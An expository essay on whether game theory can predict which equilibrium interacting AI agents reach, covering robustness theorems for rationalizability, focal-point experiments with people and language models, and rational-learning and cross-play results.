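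Continuing in this way shows that everyone with a signal below about 0.15 stays out. Once the players take that into account, so does everyone below 0.25, then everyone below 0.31, and so on up to 0.5. Above 1, investing is best whatever the other player does. The same reasoning works downwards from there, so everyone with a signal above 0.5 invests. Each player now has only one rationalizable strategy.

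The cutoff remains at 0.5 however small the errors are. If *θ* is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both players know they would gain by investing together, yet both stay out. Each is slightly unsure what the other saw, and what the other thinks it saw, and this chain of doubts eventually reaches a signal below 0. Staying out is the risk-dominant choice because a player loses 0.4 by staying out when the other invests, but 0.6 by investing when the other stays out. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two strategies each, vanishing errors of this kind always lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium. The same reasoning could select the equal division in the demand game if the players considered only 70–30 and 50–50 divisions, and if the possible games included some in which asking for 50 was best whatever the other player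 did.

Morris and Shin argued from such results that many models have several equilibria only because they make the simplifying assumptions that players have common knowledge of the payoffs and are certain of one another's behaviour in equilibrium. Players with more realistic information might have only one rational course of action. That would undercut the first premise of the argument from multiplicity, that there are several equilibria.

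Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to games with any number of players and actions, as long as each player has more reason to choose a higher action when others do. But they found that the surviving outcome may depend on fine details of the errors in the players' information. To predict the outcome, an observer would need to know those details as well as the fact that errors exist.

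### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A structure theorem for rationalizability with application to robust predictions of refinements*, showed that if a player has several rationalizable actions and the set of possible payoffs is rich enough, a slight change in the player's beliefs can make any one of those actions the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one if the beliefs change slightly again.

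A player's first-order belief is about the payoffs, its second-order belief is about the payoffs and the other players' first-order beliefs, and so on. Two sets of beliefs differ "slightly" here if they nearly match up to some high order, such as the hundredth, even if they differ completely beyond it.

Weinstein and Yildiz illustrated this with a version of Rubinstein's 1989 "e-mail game" that uses the same investment payoffs. At the start, *θ* is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only player 1 sees which. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer automatically sends player 2 a message. The two computers then keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a one-half probability of getting lost. A player whose computer has handled a hundred messages knows that *θ* is 0.4, knows that the other player knows this, and so on through a hundred levels.

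Yet this player stays out. A player 2 who has received nothing thinks *θ* is twice as likely to be −0.4 as the first message is to have been lost, and so stays out. A player 1 who has sent one message and received no reply thinks the message is twice as likely to have been lost as the reply. Player 1 therefore expects player 2 to stay out with a probability of at least two thirds, and stays out too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

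If −0.4 is replaced with 1.2, a value at which investing is always best, a player 2 who has received nothing thinks *θ* is probably 1.2 and invests, and the same chain of reasoning makes everybody invest. An observer who knew the first hundred orders of a player's beliefs could not tell which situation the player was in, although the player invests in only one of them. Weinstein and Yildiz's proof generalises this construction by starting with types for whom one action is best whatever happens and building chains of beliefs that lead back to them.

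The theorem applies directly to the demand game if players make demands in whole units and the possible payoffs vary enough. Every demand in that game is rationalizable, so each is the only rational demand under some beliefs that are almost indistinguishable from common knowledge of the game.

Weinstein and Yildiz concluded that a prediction is robust only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy. Refinements such as payoff dominance and risk dominance therefore add no robust predictions. Almost any change of beliefs can remove multiplicity, but this does not help an observer who cannot tell which change has occurred.

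### An unrefinable folk theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz (2009) extended the argument to repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*. If the players are patient enough, then for any payoffs covered by the folk theorem, except those on the edge of the range, some slight change of beliefs leaves each player with a single rationalizable plan, and all the players expect approximately those payoffs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one slight change makes a payoff of about 2.9 each the only rational outcome. A second gives one player about 3.9 and the other about 1.4, and a third gives each player only about 1.1.

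The construction starts from an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game. Player A thinks there is a tiny chance that the payoffs are different and make A's part in this equilibrium its only sensible plan. If the payoffs are the ordinary ones, A expects B to play its part, because B reasons about A in the same way. After many levels, this chain ends with a player for whom the different payoffs make its part the only sensible plan. Each player's part is also a best reply to the other's in the ordinary game, so neither has any other rational plan.

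The prediction still fails if the players have common knowledge that they are repeating the same game and of how patient they are. Weinstein and Yildiz obtained the same range of payoffs with uncertainty only about the payoffs of the game played in each round, though the players' plans are then unique only up to some date, which can be arbitrarily distant.

The result also undermines Rubinstein's conclusion that bargaining over a prize has a unique outcome, in which patient players agree at once to split it almost equally. Suppose two players with a discount factor of 0.9 demand everything and reject every offer for ten rounds, then agree that player 1 gets 99 per cent. The delay destroys about 65 per cent of the prize's value. Their plans still form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. Rubinstein excluded this equilibrium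 because it is not subgame-perfect. A player offered half the prize at the start would do better to accept.

Weinstein and Yildiz assumed a finite number of possible divisions and showed that, for any division at any date, some slight change of beliefs makes it the only rationalizable outcome. Both players are then nearly certain in advance of what will happen. A theorist can no longer dismiss that outcome as resting on empty threats, because the altered beliefs leave no rational alternative.

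The theorem is weaker for outcomes that are rationalizable but not equilibria. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played exactly twice, both players defect throughout in equilibrium. But a slight change in beliefs can make it the only rational strategy to cooperate first and then copy the other player's first move. A player with these beliefs thinks there is a small chance that the payoffs reward cooperation, and takes it as proof that they do if the other player cooperates in the first round. Two such players cooperate in both rounds, even though each expected the other to defect at first.

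### How much weight these theorems can bear

The structure theorem proves that beliefs leading to each outcome exist, but it doesn't establish how likely any agent is to have them. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledged that the beliefs in their bargaining result are complicated and hard to connect with ordinary economic facts. They also warned that a set can be large in their topological sense without having a high probability.

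The answer changes if the observer knows where the beliefs came from. Before anyone sends a message in the e-mail game, the chance that *θ* is 0.4 is only one half. Kajii and Morris (1997) considered only situations in which the intended payoffs were very likely from the start. Under that restriction, a nearby situation can still make staying out the only rational choice when *θ* is 0.4, but none can make investing the only rational choice. Chassang and Takahashi (2011) found a similar result for repeated games in which a player's moves reveal nothing about its future payoffs. In those games, an equilibrium is robust if the actions it prescribes in each round are risk-dominant once the players count the effects on later rounds. Weinstein and Yildiz had in mind parties who simply arrive with their beliefs. AI systems may be an intermediate case, because developers could know much about the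 process that produced a system's beliefs.

The theorem also depends on the *richness assumption*. In one-round games, this requires that for every action, some possible payoffs make it the best choice whatever the others do. Penta (2013) writes in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that this essentially means giving up all common knowledge about payoffs. The assumption would fail if agents knew that no possible payoffs would make a certain threat worth carrying out for its own sake.

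In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) dropped this assumption and worked out exactly when the theorem still holds. One of Wang's examples shows how much depends on which possibilities the players cannot rule out. Player 1 can take a safe option that gives each player a payoff of 2, or enter a second stage in which each player chooses left or right without seeing the other's choice. If the choices match, each player gets 3. If they differ, player 2 gets 0, and player 1 gets *ω* after choosing left or −*ω* after choosing right.

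If the players have common knowledge that *ω* is 0, every strategy is rationalizable. Suppose instead that both start out certain that *ω* is 0, but it could conceivably be 4, and player 1 would know if it were. If it were 4, left would be player 1's best choice whatever player 2 did. This remote possibility is enough to robustly predict that player 1 enters and both choose left. If −4 is also conceivable, that prediction no longer holds robustly, because the reasoning can also lead to right or to the safe option. Slight changes in belief can then select any rationalizable strategy, so no narrower prediction is robust.

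A further assumption is that everyone reasons about beliefs to unlimited depth and that this is common belief. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, relaxed this assumption very slightly. In their model, all the players may reason without limit, believe that the others do, and believe that the others believe this, up to some high but finite level. The chain of beliefs can then end with a player who thinks only about the payoffs and thinks the other might take any action. In the investment game with *θ* at 0.4, both actions are reasonable for such a player. Both are therefore reasonable for someone who expects to meet that player, and so on up the chain.

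This reverses Carlsson and van Damme's result. As the errors in the investment game vanish, both actions remain rationalizable for every signal between 0 and 1. More generally, Heifetz and Kets found models with almost-common belief in unlimited reasoning in which every *strict* equilibrium survives slight changes in beliefs. An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by deviating alone. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends the result to cases in which limited reasoning is only an "extremely remote rumor".

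Superintelligent agents would not necessarily escape this. A finite machine can represent an infinite hierarchy with a formula, as mathematicians do, so limited memory does not imply limited depth. But common belief in unlimited depth requires certainty at every level, and two agents that have just met could hardly have such certainty. The absence of that common belief both helps and hinders a forecaster, because a theory that picks out one strict equilibrium no longer collapses when beliefs shift slightly, but rival theories that pick out other strict equilibria also survive such shifts.

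### Whether inspection or shared training could help

Agents that can read each other's code may be able to create the common knowledge that is so hard to reach in these models. A joint inspection could do better than an exchange of reports, because each side would see the result and see that the other had seen it. Exchanging reports would not be enough, because each confirmation adds only one level of knowledge about what the other side knows, as in the e-mail game.

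The inspection need not be perfect. Suppose whenever it succeeds, each agent is at least 90 per cent sure that it succeeded for both. With *θ* at 0.4, an agent that expects the other to invest after a successful inspection expects at least 0.3 from investing, so investment by both is an equilibrium. The e-mail game is different because, however many messages have arrived, a player always thinks it more likely than not that the other has seen one fewer. The result depends on whether confidence stays high at every level, which a count of the levels does not show. Weinstein and Yildiz note that other theorists, beginning with Monderer and Samet in 1989, have measured the closeness of beliefs so that similar beliefs produce similar behaviour.

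However, common knowledge of the payoffs would not select an outcome. Even after the successful inspection, staying out is still one of the equilibria. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, report the same difficulty in economics, where public information such as market prices can restore the multiple equilibria that private errors had removed. Agents would have to learn about each other's expectations and plans as well as their payoffs.

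In Clifton's model, inspection would prevent the threat from being carried out if it revealed either the target's estimate or the threatener's ability to commit. But it would also give each side a reason to settle its own beliefs or commitments before the inspection, much as in a commitment race. If targets can verify commitments, a threatener that can commit gets its payoff of 10 every time. If threateners can read targets' estimates, a target does better with a low estimate or a firm policy of refusing.

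Wang's results show how this could happen when agents are unsure who can observe whom. Suppose two players choose their actions separately, but each suspects that the other might see its choice before acting. A robust prediction can then rule out all of a player's actions except the one it would choose if it moved first and the other player saw its choice, and its best reply to the action the other player would choose in that position. In Chicken, these two actions are standing firm and yielding, so the prediction rules out nothing. But if both know that player 1 can never see player 2's choice first, while player 2 might see player 1's, the robust prediction is that player 1 stands firm and player 2 yields, so player 1 benefits from being known to be unable to see player 2's choice.

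Shared training could supply a common prior more directly. If two copies of one system each knew that the other was a copy, they would know each other's starting beliefs by examining their own, and in Clifton's model they would never carry out threats against each other. They could still face many equilibria in the demand game, since a common prior does not determine what either should ask for. Systems from different developers would share less. Even if they had learned from much of the same data and agreed on nearly every question it settles, they might disagree about how likely a stranger is to carry out a threat, because the data rarely settles that.

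## Focal points

Two agents that know little about each other's beliefs can still reach the same equilibrium if one option stands out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a *focal point* in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960.

Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if neither could contact the other. According to the American Economic Association, they said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. That answer depends on what people know about the city and about one another. The payoffs do not explain it, because any other place and time would have worked just as well if both people had chosen it.

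Schelling thought that the same process could settle conflicts. Suppose two armies are advancing towards each other, and each commander wants as much land as possible but would rather stop than fight. If a river lies between them, both may stop there without communicating. The river may leave one side with much less land, but its commander has little choice, because there is no other line at which each would expect the other to stop.

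Focal points could matter even when the parties can talk. If talks have a deadline, each side must make a last demand without hearing the other's, as in the demand game. The outcome that would stand out at that moment also affects what they will settle for earlier. Schelling told Region Focus (2005), the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that negotiators need something that leads them to expect the same outcome.

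Some focal points, such as an equal division or the Nash bargaining solution, can be identified from the payoffs. Others come from a name, a precedent or a landmark that a payoff table leaves out, so two games with identical payoffs can have different focal points.

### Conventions and fairness norms

A *convention* is an equilibrium that a population keeps playing because its members expect one another to. In *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions that arose without agreement, including those of language. Drivers keep to the right because other drivers do, even if that side never stood out. A focal point, by contrast, can help strangers coordinate without any shared history. The two overlap because precedent makes an option stand out. In their survey of the evidence, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) found it unclear whether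 focal points give rise to conventions or the reverse.

People may follow a fairness norm even when it does nothing to help them coordinate. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a division of some money, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People often refuse offers below 20 per cent. A focal point cannot explain this, because the second player has already seen the offer and has nothing left to coordinate. A focal point might explain why proposers often offer half, but so might a taste for equality or a fear of refusal. Which explanation is right matters for prediction, because an agent that splits equally only because equality stands out has no reason to give anything up to defend an equal split.

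### Matching without talking

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) and a companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games*, tested Schelling's idea with games in which only the names of the options could help players match. Bardsley and colleagues later ran similar tests with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants were asked simply to pick an option in some questions and to match a partner in others.

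One question asked people to choose from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When they simply picked one, two people chosen at random gave the same answer about 24 per cent of the time, barely more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. When they tried to match each other, this rose to 58 per cent because many chose Florida. Another question asked whether they would rather win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Trying to match raised the rate from 29 to 87 per cent because most chose money. People trying to match were evidently not just naming their favourites. The figures are calculated from scores in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which reused the questions to test AI systems.

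*Level-k* theory is one of two proposed explanations for how people coordinate on focal points. It assumes an imaginary level-0 player who follows an impulse, such as naming whatever comes to mind first. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players call heads slightly more often than tails, players at every higher level always call heads.

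Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the other theory, *team reasoning*. Each player asks "what should we do?", looks for the rule that would work best if both followed it, and does their part.

The theories can predict different choices. Suppose two players must match on one of three options. Two are worth 10 to each player and look identical, while the third is worth 9 to each. Players drawn to the higher payoffs have to guess between the first two, so they match half the time and get 5 on average. Team reasoners choose the third option, which both can single out, and get 9. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found that people were less inclined to reason as a team when the option they could both single out was worse for both than the others, as it is here. They were more inclined to do so when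 that option gave more equal payoffs. People may well use both kinds of reasoning, depending on the game.

Neither level-k theory nor team reasoning derives focal points from rationality alone. A rational player should call heads if the other player will, but the same is true of tails. Level-k theory breaks this tie with the psychological impulses of level-0 players. Team reasoning comes closer, because it explains why two players would choose the better of two equilibria when ordinary best-reply reasoning allows either. But a team can only use distinctions that both members notice, and rationality doesn't determine what they notice. When the players' interests conflict, they may also disagree about what is best for the team.

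### When interests conflict

Even a tiny conflict of interest can make a focal point much less useful. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich had pairs of people choose between options labelled X and Y, with a reward only if they matched. When each player got $5 for either match, 76 per cent chose X, and randomly paired players matched 64 per cent of the time. They then paid one player more for matching on X and the other more for matching on Y. With payoffs of $5.10 and $5, the match rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected if both players had chosen at random. It was 46 per cent when the larger payoff was $6 and 47 per cent when it was $10.

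Crawford and colleagues thought that level-k reasoning might explain the odd pattern. Suppose level-0 players choose the option that favours them 53 per cent of the time. A level-1 player can then expect $2.65 from yielding, which means choosing the option that favours the other player. Holding out for the option that favours oneself is worth about $2.40 when the larger payoff is $5.10, but $2.82 when it is $6. Level-1 players on both sides therefore yield in the first case and hold out in the second, and they fail to coordinate in both. In the experiment, too, players tended to avoid the option that favoured them at $5.10 and to choose it at $6 and $10.

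Labels help players coordinate somewhat better when the task looks like bargaining. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which two players claimed discs on a board and got nothing if both claimed the same one. When each player had one disc nearby, "take the nearer one" was an obvious rule. With no conflict of interest, players earned 84 per cent of the available money when the discs' positions suggested this rule and 47 per cent when they didn't. With discs worth 6 and 5, the figures were 65 and 49 per cent. With discs worth 10 and 1, they were 37 and 35 per cent, so the rule made almost no difference.

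In a version where players had 90 seconds to see each other's claims and revise their own, they rarely left money unclaimed and kept inequality as low as they could. The discs' positions affected only who got the larger share when several agreements were equally good on both counts. The positions thus mattered much less than efficiency and equality, although Schelling had expected such cues to work in open bargaining too.

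Facts about the players can affect coordination more than the names of their options do. In a 1993 experiment, pairs of players had to coordinate on one of two outcomes, each giving one player 600 points and the other 200. They reached the outcome that favoured player 1 only 19 per cent of the time. When both knew that player 1 chose first, although player 2 could not see the choice, the figure rose to 62 per cent. It reached 96 per cent when player 1 could send a non-binding message. Even a hidden commitment might therefore make a rival yield, if both sides know who committed first and treat that as a reason to favour one of them.

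A bargaining problem can also have more than one focal point. In a 1992 experiment, two players had to pool four aces to earn £10 and then made simultaneous demands. When one held three aces and the other held one, about half of the players asked for £5. But a third of those with one ace asked for only £2.50, and about a quarter of those with three asked for £6, apparently as a compromise between an equal split and one in proportion to the aces. If one player asked for £6 and the other asked for £5, the demands added up to more than £10 and both got nothing.

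### Teaching people what to expect

*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) showed that experience can change the outcome of bargaining even when the game stays the same. Two players bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, $40 for one player and $10 for the other. Because each player could only win their own prize or nothing, the number of tickets measured their utility, and the Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets whatever the prizes are.

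Earlier experiments had found that people divided the tickets about equally when they knew only their own prize. When they knew both prizes, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings. For prizes of $40 and $10, that means 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player, worth $8 to each.

Roth and Schoumaker divided 30 students into three groups. In each round, both players made a demand and then either repeated it or accepted the other's offer. For 15 rounds, one group unknowingly played against computers that pushed them towards the 20–80 division, another against computers that pushed them towards 50–50, and the third group played among themselves. Every student then played ten rounds against real opponents from their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in the last five of the earlier rounds.

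When they reached agreement, the $40 players averaged 27 tickets in the first group, 50 in the second and 43 in the third. The differences did not fade over the ten rounds, since players kept meeting opponents who shared their expectations. Each trained group failed to agree 9 times in 50, and the untrained group failed 15 times, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Roth and Schoumaker suggested that bargaining theory might need "culture-dependent" models, in which researchers measure some of the players' expectations instead of deducing them. Because players could see one another's records, the experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last among strangers whose records were hidden.

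### Focal points in language models

Aharon and colleagues put the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 large language models, which are AI systems trained largely on human text. Their main comparison pooled seven models from three families (Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss). Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The score is the chance that two answers picked at random match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives a score of 5.

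When asked only to pick, the models agreed more than people did, because people's tastes differ. When asked to match, the pooled models were competitive with people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Models did better when paired with models from their own family. The table shows average matching scores with plain instructions and with a prompt to think about what people from the city would like.

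| Questions and instructions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, cultural prompt | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, cultural prompt | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

(Aharon and colleagues also state that people still beat single families in Nottingham, which does not fit their own figures for Llama.)

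When asked to match on a prize, the models most often chose chocolate, and two of their answers picked at random matched 54 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for people. For the five places, the models tended to choose whichever came first in the list. Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

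Longer reasoning did not help. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned for longer, it often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first option anyway. When prompted to think about Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. Model size helped more consistently than longer reasoning.

Aharon and colleagues used another game with discs on a board to see what happens when interests conflict. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Two people together earned about 51 points over the whole set of games. When GPT-oss-120B replaced one of them, playing against people's recorded choices, the total rose to about 61 and both sides earned more. Its play resembled a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearer player.

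A program that claimed everything earned even more than the model, 37 points to 29 in one seat, while the person on the other side lost 11. If both sides had used that program, each would have lost about 21. The opponents were recordings that could not retaliate or learn, so the result is weak evidence about how two such models would bargain with each other.

### Whether superintelligent agents would share focal points

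Superintelligent agents that learned from much of the same data may share focal points if they are closely related, since models matched better within a family. The evidence is weaker for less closely related agents. All the models had learned from human writing, yet mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's lowered the matching score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, compared with people alone.

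The models had learned from common data what people would choose, but they did not consistently use that knowledge unless prompted. On a question about five times of the week, people chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. With the cultural prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 out of 5.

Mathematical simplicity might provide focal points that don't depend on culture. Aharon and colleagues point out that players can choose the same option even if they rank most options differently, provided they agree on which options are interchangeable and only one option has no equivalent. In the demand game, swapping the two players turns 70–30 into 30–70 but leaves 50–50 unchanged, so 50–50 stands out to anyone who sees the players as interchangeable.

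Real disputes are rarely so symmetrical. In the war between A and B, where fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, an equal division gives A 0.5 of the territory. A division that leaves both sides equally better off than fighting gives A 0.6, and one in proportion to what each would get from war gives A 0.625. If A insists on the proportional division and B on the equal one, they go to war. Greater intelligence would help both sides find all three of these simple rules, but it would not determine which one they should use.

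The opposite view is that superintelligent agents would see so many candidates that none would stand out. Near Future Laboratory's *More on schelling point* (2003) argues that people can match on a number only because they know few ways of classifying numbers and may know the same ones, whereas "to a mind of sufficient scope every number is unique." The models that identified a prime number or a football title fit this argument. So does an experiment with people in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024). People given two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin readily match on Tianjin, the option that doesn't belong, but they don't reliably match on the odd one out when some of the options are prominent.

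However, noticing more candidates does not make them equally attractive. If two agents each choose the same option with probability 0.9, they match at least 81 per cent of the time, whether there are ten alternatives or a million. More thought does not always make matching harder either. Isoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did. Capable agents could also agree to ignore most of what they notice and choose what a typical human would, much as the models did when prompted. This would work if both agents knew of the arrangement, but strangers would first have to converge on humans as their reference point.

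The first view therefore seems more plausible for related systems with no conflict of interest, and the second is too strong as a general claim. Bargaining is a harder case for both views, because an agent that sees many possible focal points can look for one that favours it. Isoni and colleagues considered it an open question whether sophisticated people would steer negotiations towards such cues. Agents that did so might each propose a different focal point and have a good argument for it.

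## Learning and training history

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may not need a shared focal point, because each can learn from experience what the other tends to do. Game theorists have found conditions under which this learning leads rational players to an equilibrium, but the players' initial beliefs can determine which one. An observer may therefore need to know those beliefs to predict the outcome. An AI system gets its initial beliefs largely from its training, which people can observe and partly control.

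### Learning to predict an opponent

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using for the whole game, updates it after every round, and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. The theorem does not require a common prior, but each prior must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. The players then learn to predict one another. Because each chooses a best reply to accurate predictions, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

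*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until a particular round or until someone defects, and then defect forever. One such strategy never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, its best reply is also one of them, so both priors contain a grain of truth. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

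Their priors determine which of these happens. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and each player thinks the other will either always defect or never defect first. A player does better to start by cooperating if it gives the second possibility a probability above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Two players who both start above that threshold cooperate forever, and two who both start below it defect forever. In each case, each player sees behaviour it had thought possible, and nothing that happens later gives it a reason to change course.

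Leike and colleagues point out that the example also fails if the players add tit-for-tat (copying the other's last move) to the list of possible strategies, because the best reply is then no longer on the list. John Nachbar argued in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Games* (1997) and later papers that in many games it is similarly hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the strategies rational players would adopt if they held those beliefs. Making the list longer does not easily solve the problem, because an agent that can find the best reply to everything on a list usually has to be more powerful than anything on it.

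### A game in which prediction fails

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, made no assumptions about the players' priors or how they learn, and found that prediction can still fail. Their example is matching pennies, in which players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for each player to show heads half the time. Each player can then predict the probability that the other will show heads, but not the other's next choice.

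Foster and Young replaced the dollar with snacks. A wins an ice cream cone if both coins are heads and a milkshake if both are tails. B wins a Coke if only A's coin is heads and a bag of chips if only B's is. They play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days and seems due to show tails. A therefore decides to show tails too. But if B is also good at predicting, B will foresee this and show heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Whenever both players are certain to show a particular side, one of them must have predicted wrongly, because an accurate prediction would have led that player to show the other side. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomise.

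A rational player will randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, the values B places on the four outcomes must happen to make the two expected values equal at that probability. Each value could be any number within some range, while the history of play on any given day allows only finitely many predictions, so the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

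This simple argument assumes that players care only about the current day. Patient players might follow elaborate patterns, so Foster and Young needed a longer proof. If both players predicted well, neither could expect to gain much from then on, since one player's win is the other's loss. Both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row, because a player who nearly always showed the same side would be easy to beat. Each would then have to be exactly indifferent between showing heads in all of those rounds and showing tails in all of them, which again has probability zero.

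The theorem covers two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium requires the players to randomise over all their actions. When small private differences are added to the payoffs, then for almost all the resulting payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not settle near an equilibrium. This is true even if the players correctly use everything that past play reveals to form their beliefs.

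Bargaining, however, is only partly a conflict. In the demand game, two players who each expect a 50–50 division can both demand 50 for certain, and slight differences in how they value the prize give neither a reason to change. Foster and Young extended a weaker result to every finite game, but only by letting payoffs vary so widely that any game might turn out to resemble matching pennies. Their argument also depends on exact rationality, since a player willing to accept a negligibly lower payoff could randomise without being indifferent. And it assumes that players learn only from one another's actions, which would not be true of agents that could inspect each other's code. The theorem seems more relevant to fighting a war, where each side must guess where the other will attack or defend, than to negotiating a settlement.

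Foster and Young also noted that an outside observer may see regular averages even when the players cannot predict each other. In *fictitious play*, each player uses the frequency of the other's past choices as a forecast and plays the best reply to it. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium, although neither player is randomising. An observer who knew the players' preferences and forecasting rule could predict nearly every move.

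### Restoring the grain of truth

For a player's prior to contain a grain of truth about an equally sophisticated opponent, it must cover agents that are themselves trying to predict the player. Leike and colleagues handled this circularity with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. The oracle reports whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if that program also queries the oracle. This could lead to a contradiction if a program queried which output it was more likely to give and then gave the other one. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, which makes the two outputs equally likely.

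Programs with access to the oracle can carry out every computable strategy, as well as the best replies to a very wide range of priors over everything such programs can do. A player with such a prior therefore assigns some probability to opponents who reason exactly as it does. No computer can run the oracle itself. A program can approximate it ever more closely, but the remaining error is unknown at any point.

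In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, acknowledged that the earlier work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They supplied the missing proof that Bayesian players with suitable priors over this class approach an equilibrium when they repeat a game they know. This does not contradict Foster and Young. If payoffs can take any value in a continuous range, almost all of them are numbers that no program can compute, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers.

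Players who do not know what game they are in may never learn, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, one player of matching pennies endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. Each could win more often by playing differently, but each starts out nearly certain that any departure from its pattern will lead to a payoff of zero forever, so neither tries one. Agents can avoid this problem with *Thompson sampling*, in which they pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and act for a while as if it were true. They then explore enough to approach an equilibrium in any computable environment. But such exploration might be reckless in a dispute where one wrong move could be fatal.

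None of these theorems predicts which equilibrium the players will reach. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting one consistent set of beliefs, which all the players know. The players therefore start with a shared way of selecting an equilibrium. In a game such as Chicken, different oracles could support different equilibria, and the theorems do not cover agents that rely on different oracles.

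### Agents trained apart

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem when they paired agents from separate training runs. In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. *Cross-play* means testing it with a partner from a separate run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used both in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must communicate through a few permitted hints. One kind of agent scored about 24 points out of 25 with its training partners but fewer than 3 on average with partners from other runs, because each pair had developed a private code.

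Other-Play trains agents to do well even if their partner has relabelled interchangeable options, such as the colours of the cards. This prevents them from relying on arbitrary codes, and it raised the average cross-play score for those agents to about 15. The method works because the partners have identical interests and the game has symmetries that can be identified in both training runs. It helps less when the partners' interests differ.

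Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied that harder case. In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between Bach and Stravinsky and get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach gives the larger total and Stravinsky the more equal split, so a different principle favours each outcome. In a second game, players move around a grid collecting coins. They earn the most in total by always collecting a shared coin together, but one player gains more from this than the other. To make the outcome more equal, the favoured player must sometimes let the other take a separate coin without retaliating.

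Stastny and colleagues compared these games with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and another coin game, each of which has one obvious way to cooperate. They used two training methods. In LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", each agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. The second method is a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns to maximise a chosen measure of the players' joint welfare and punishes a partner who departs from the resulting plan.

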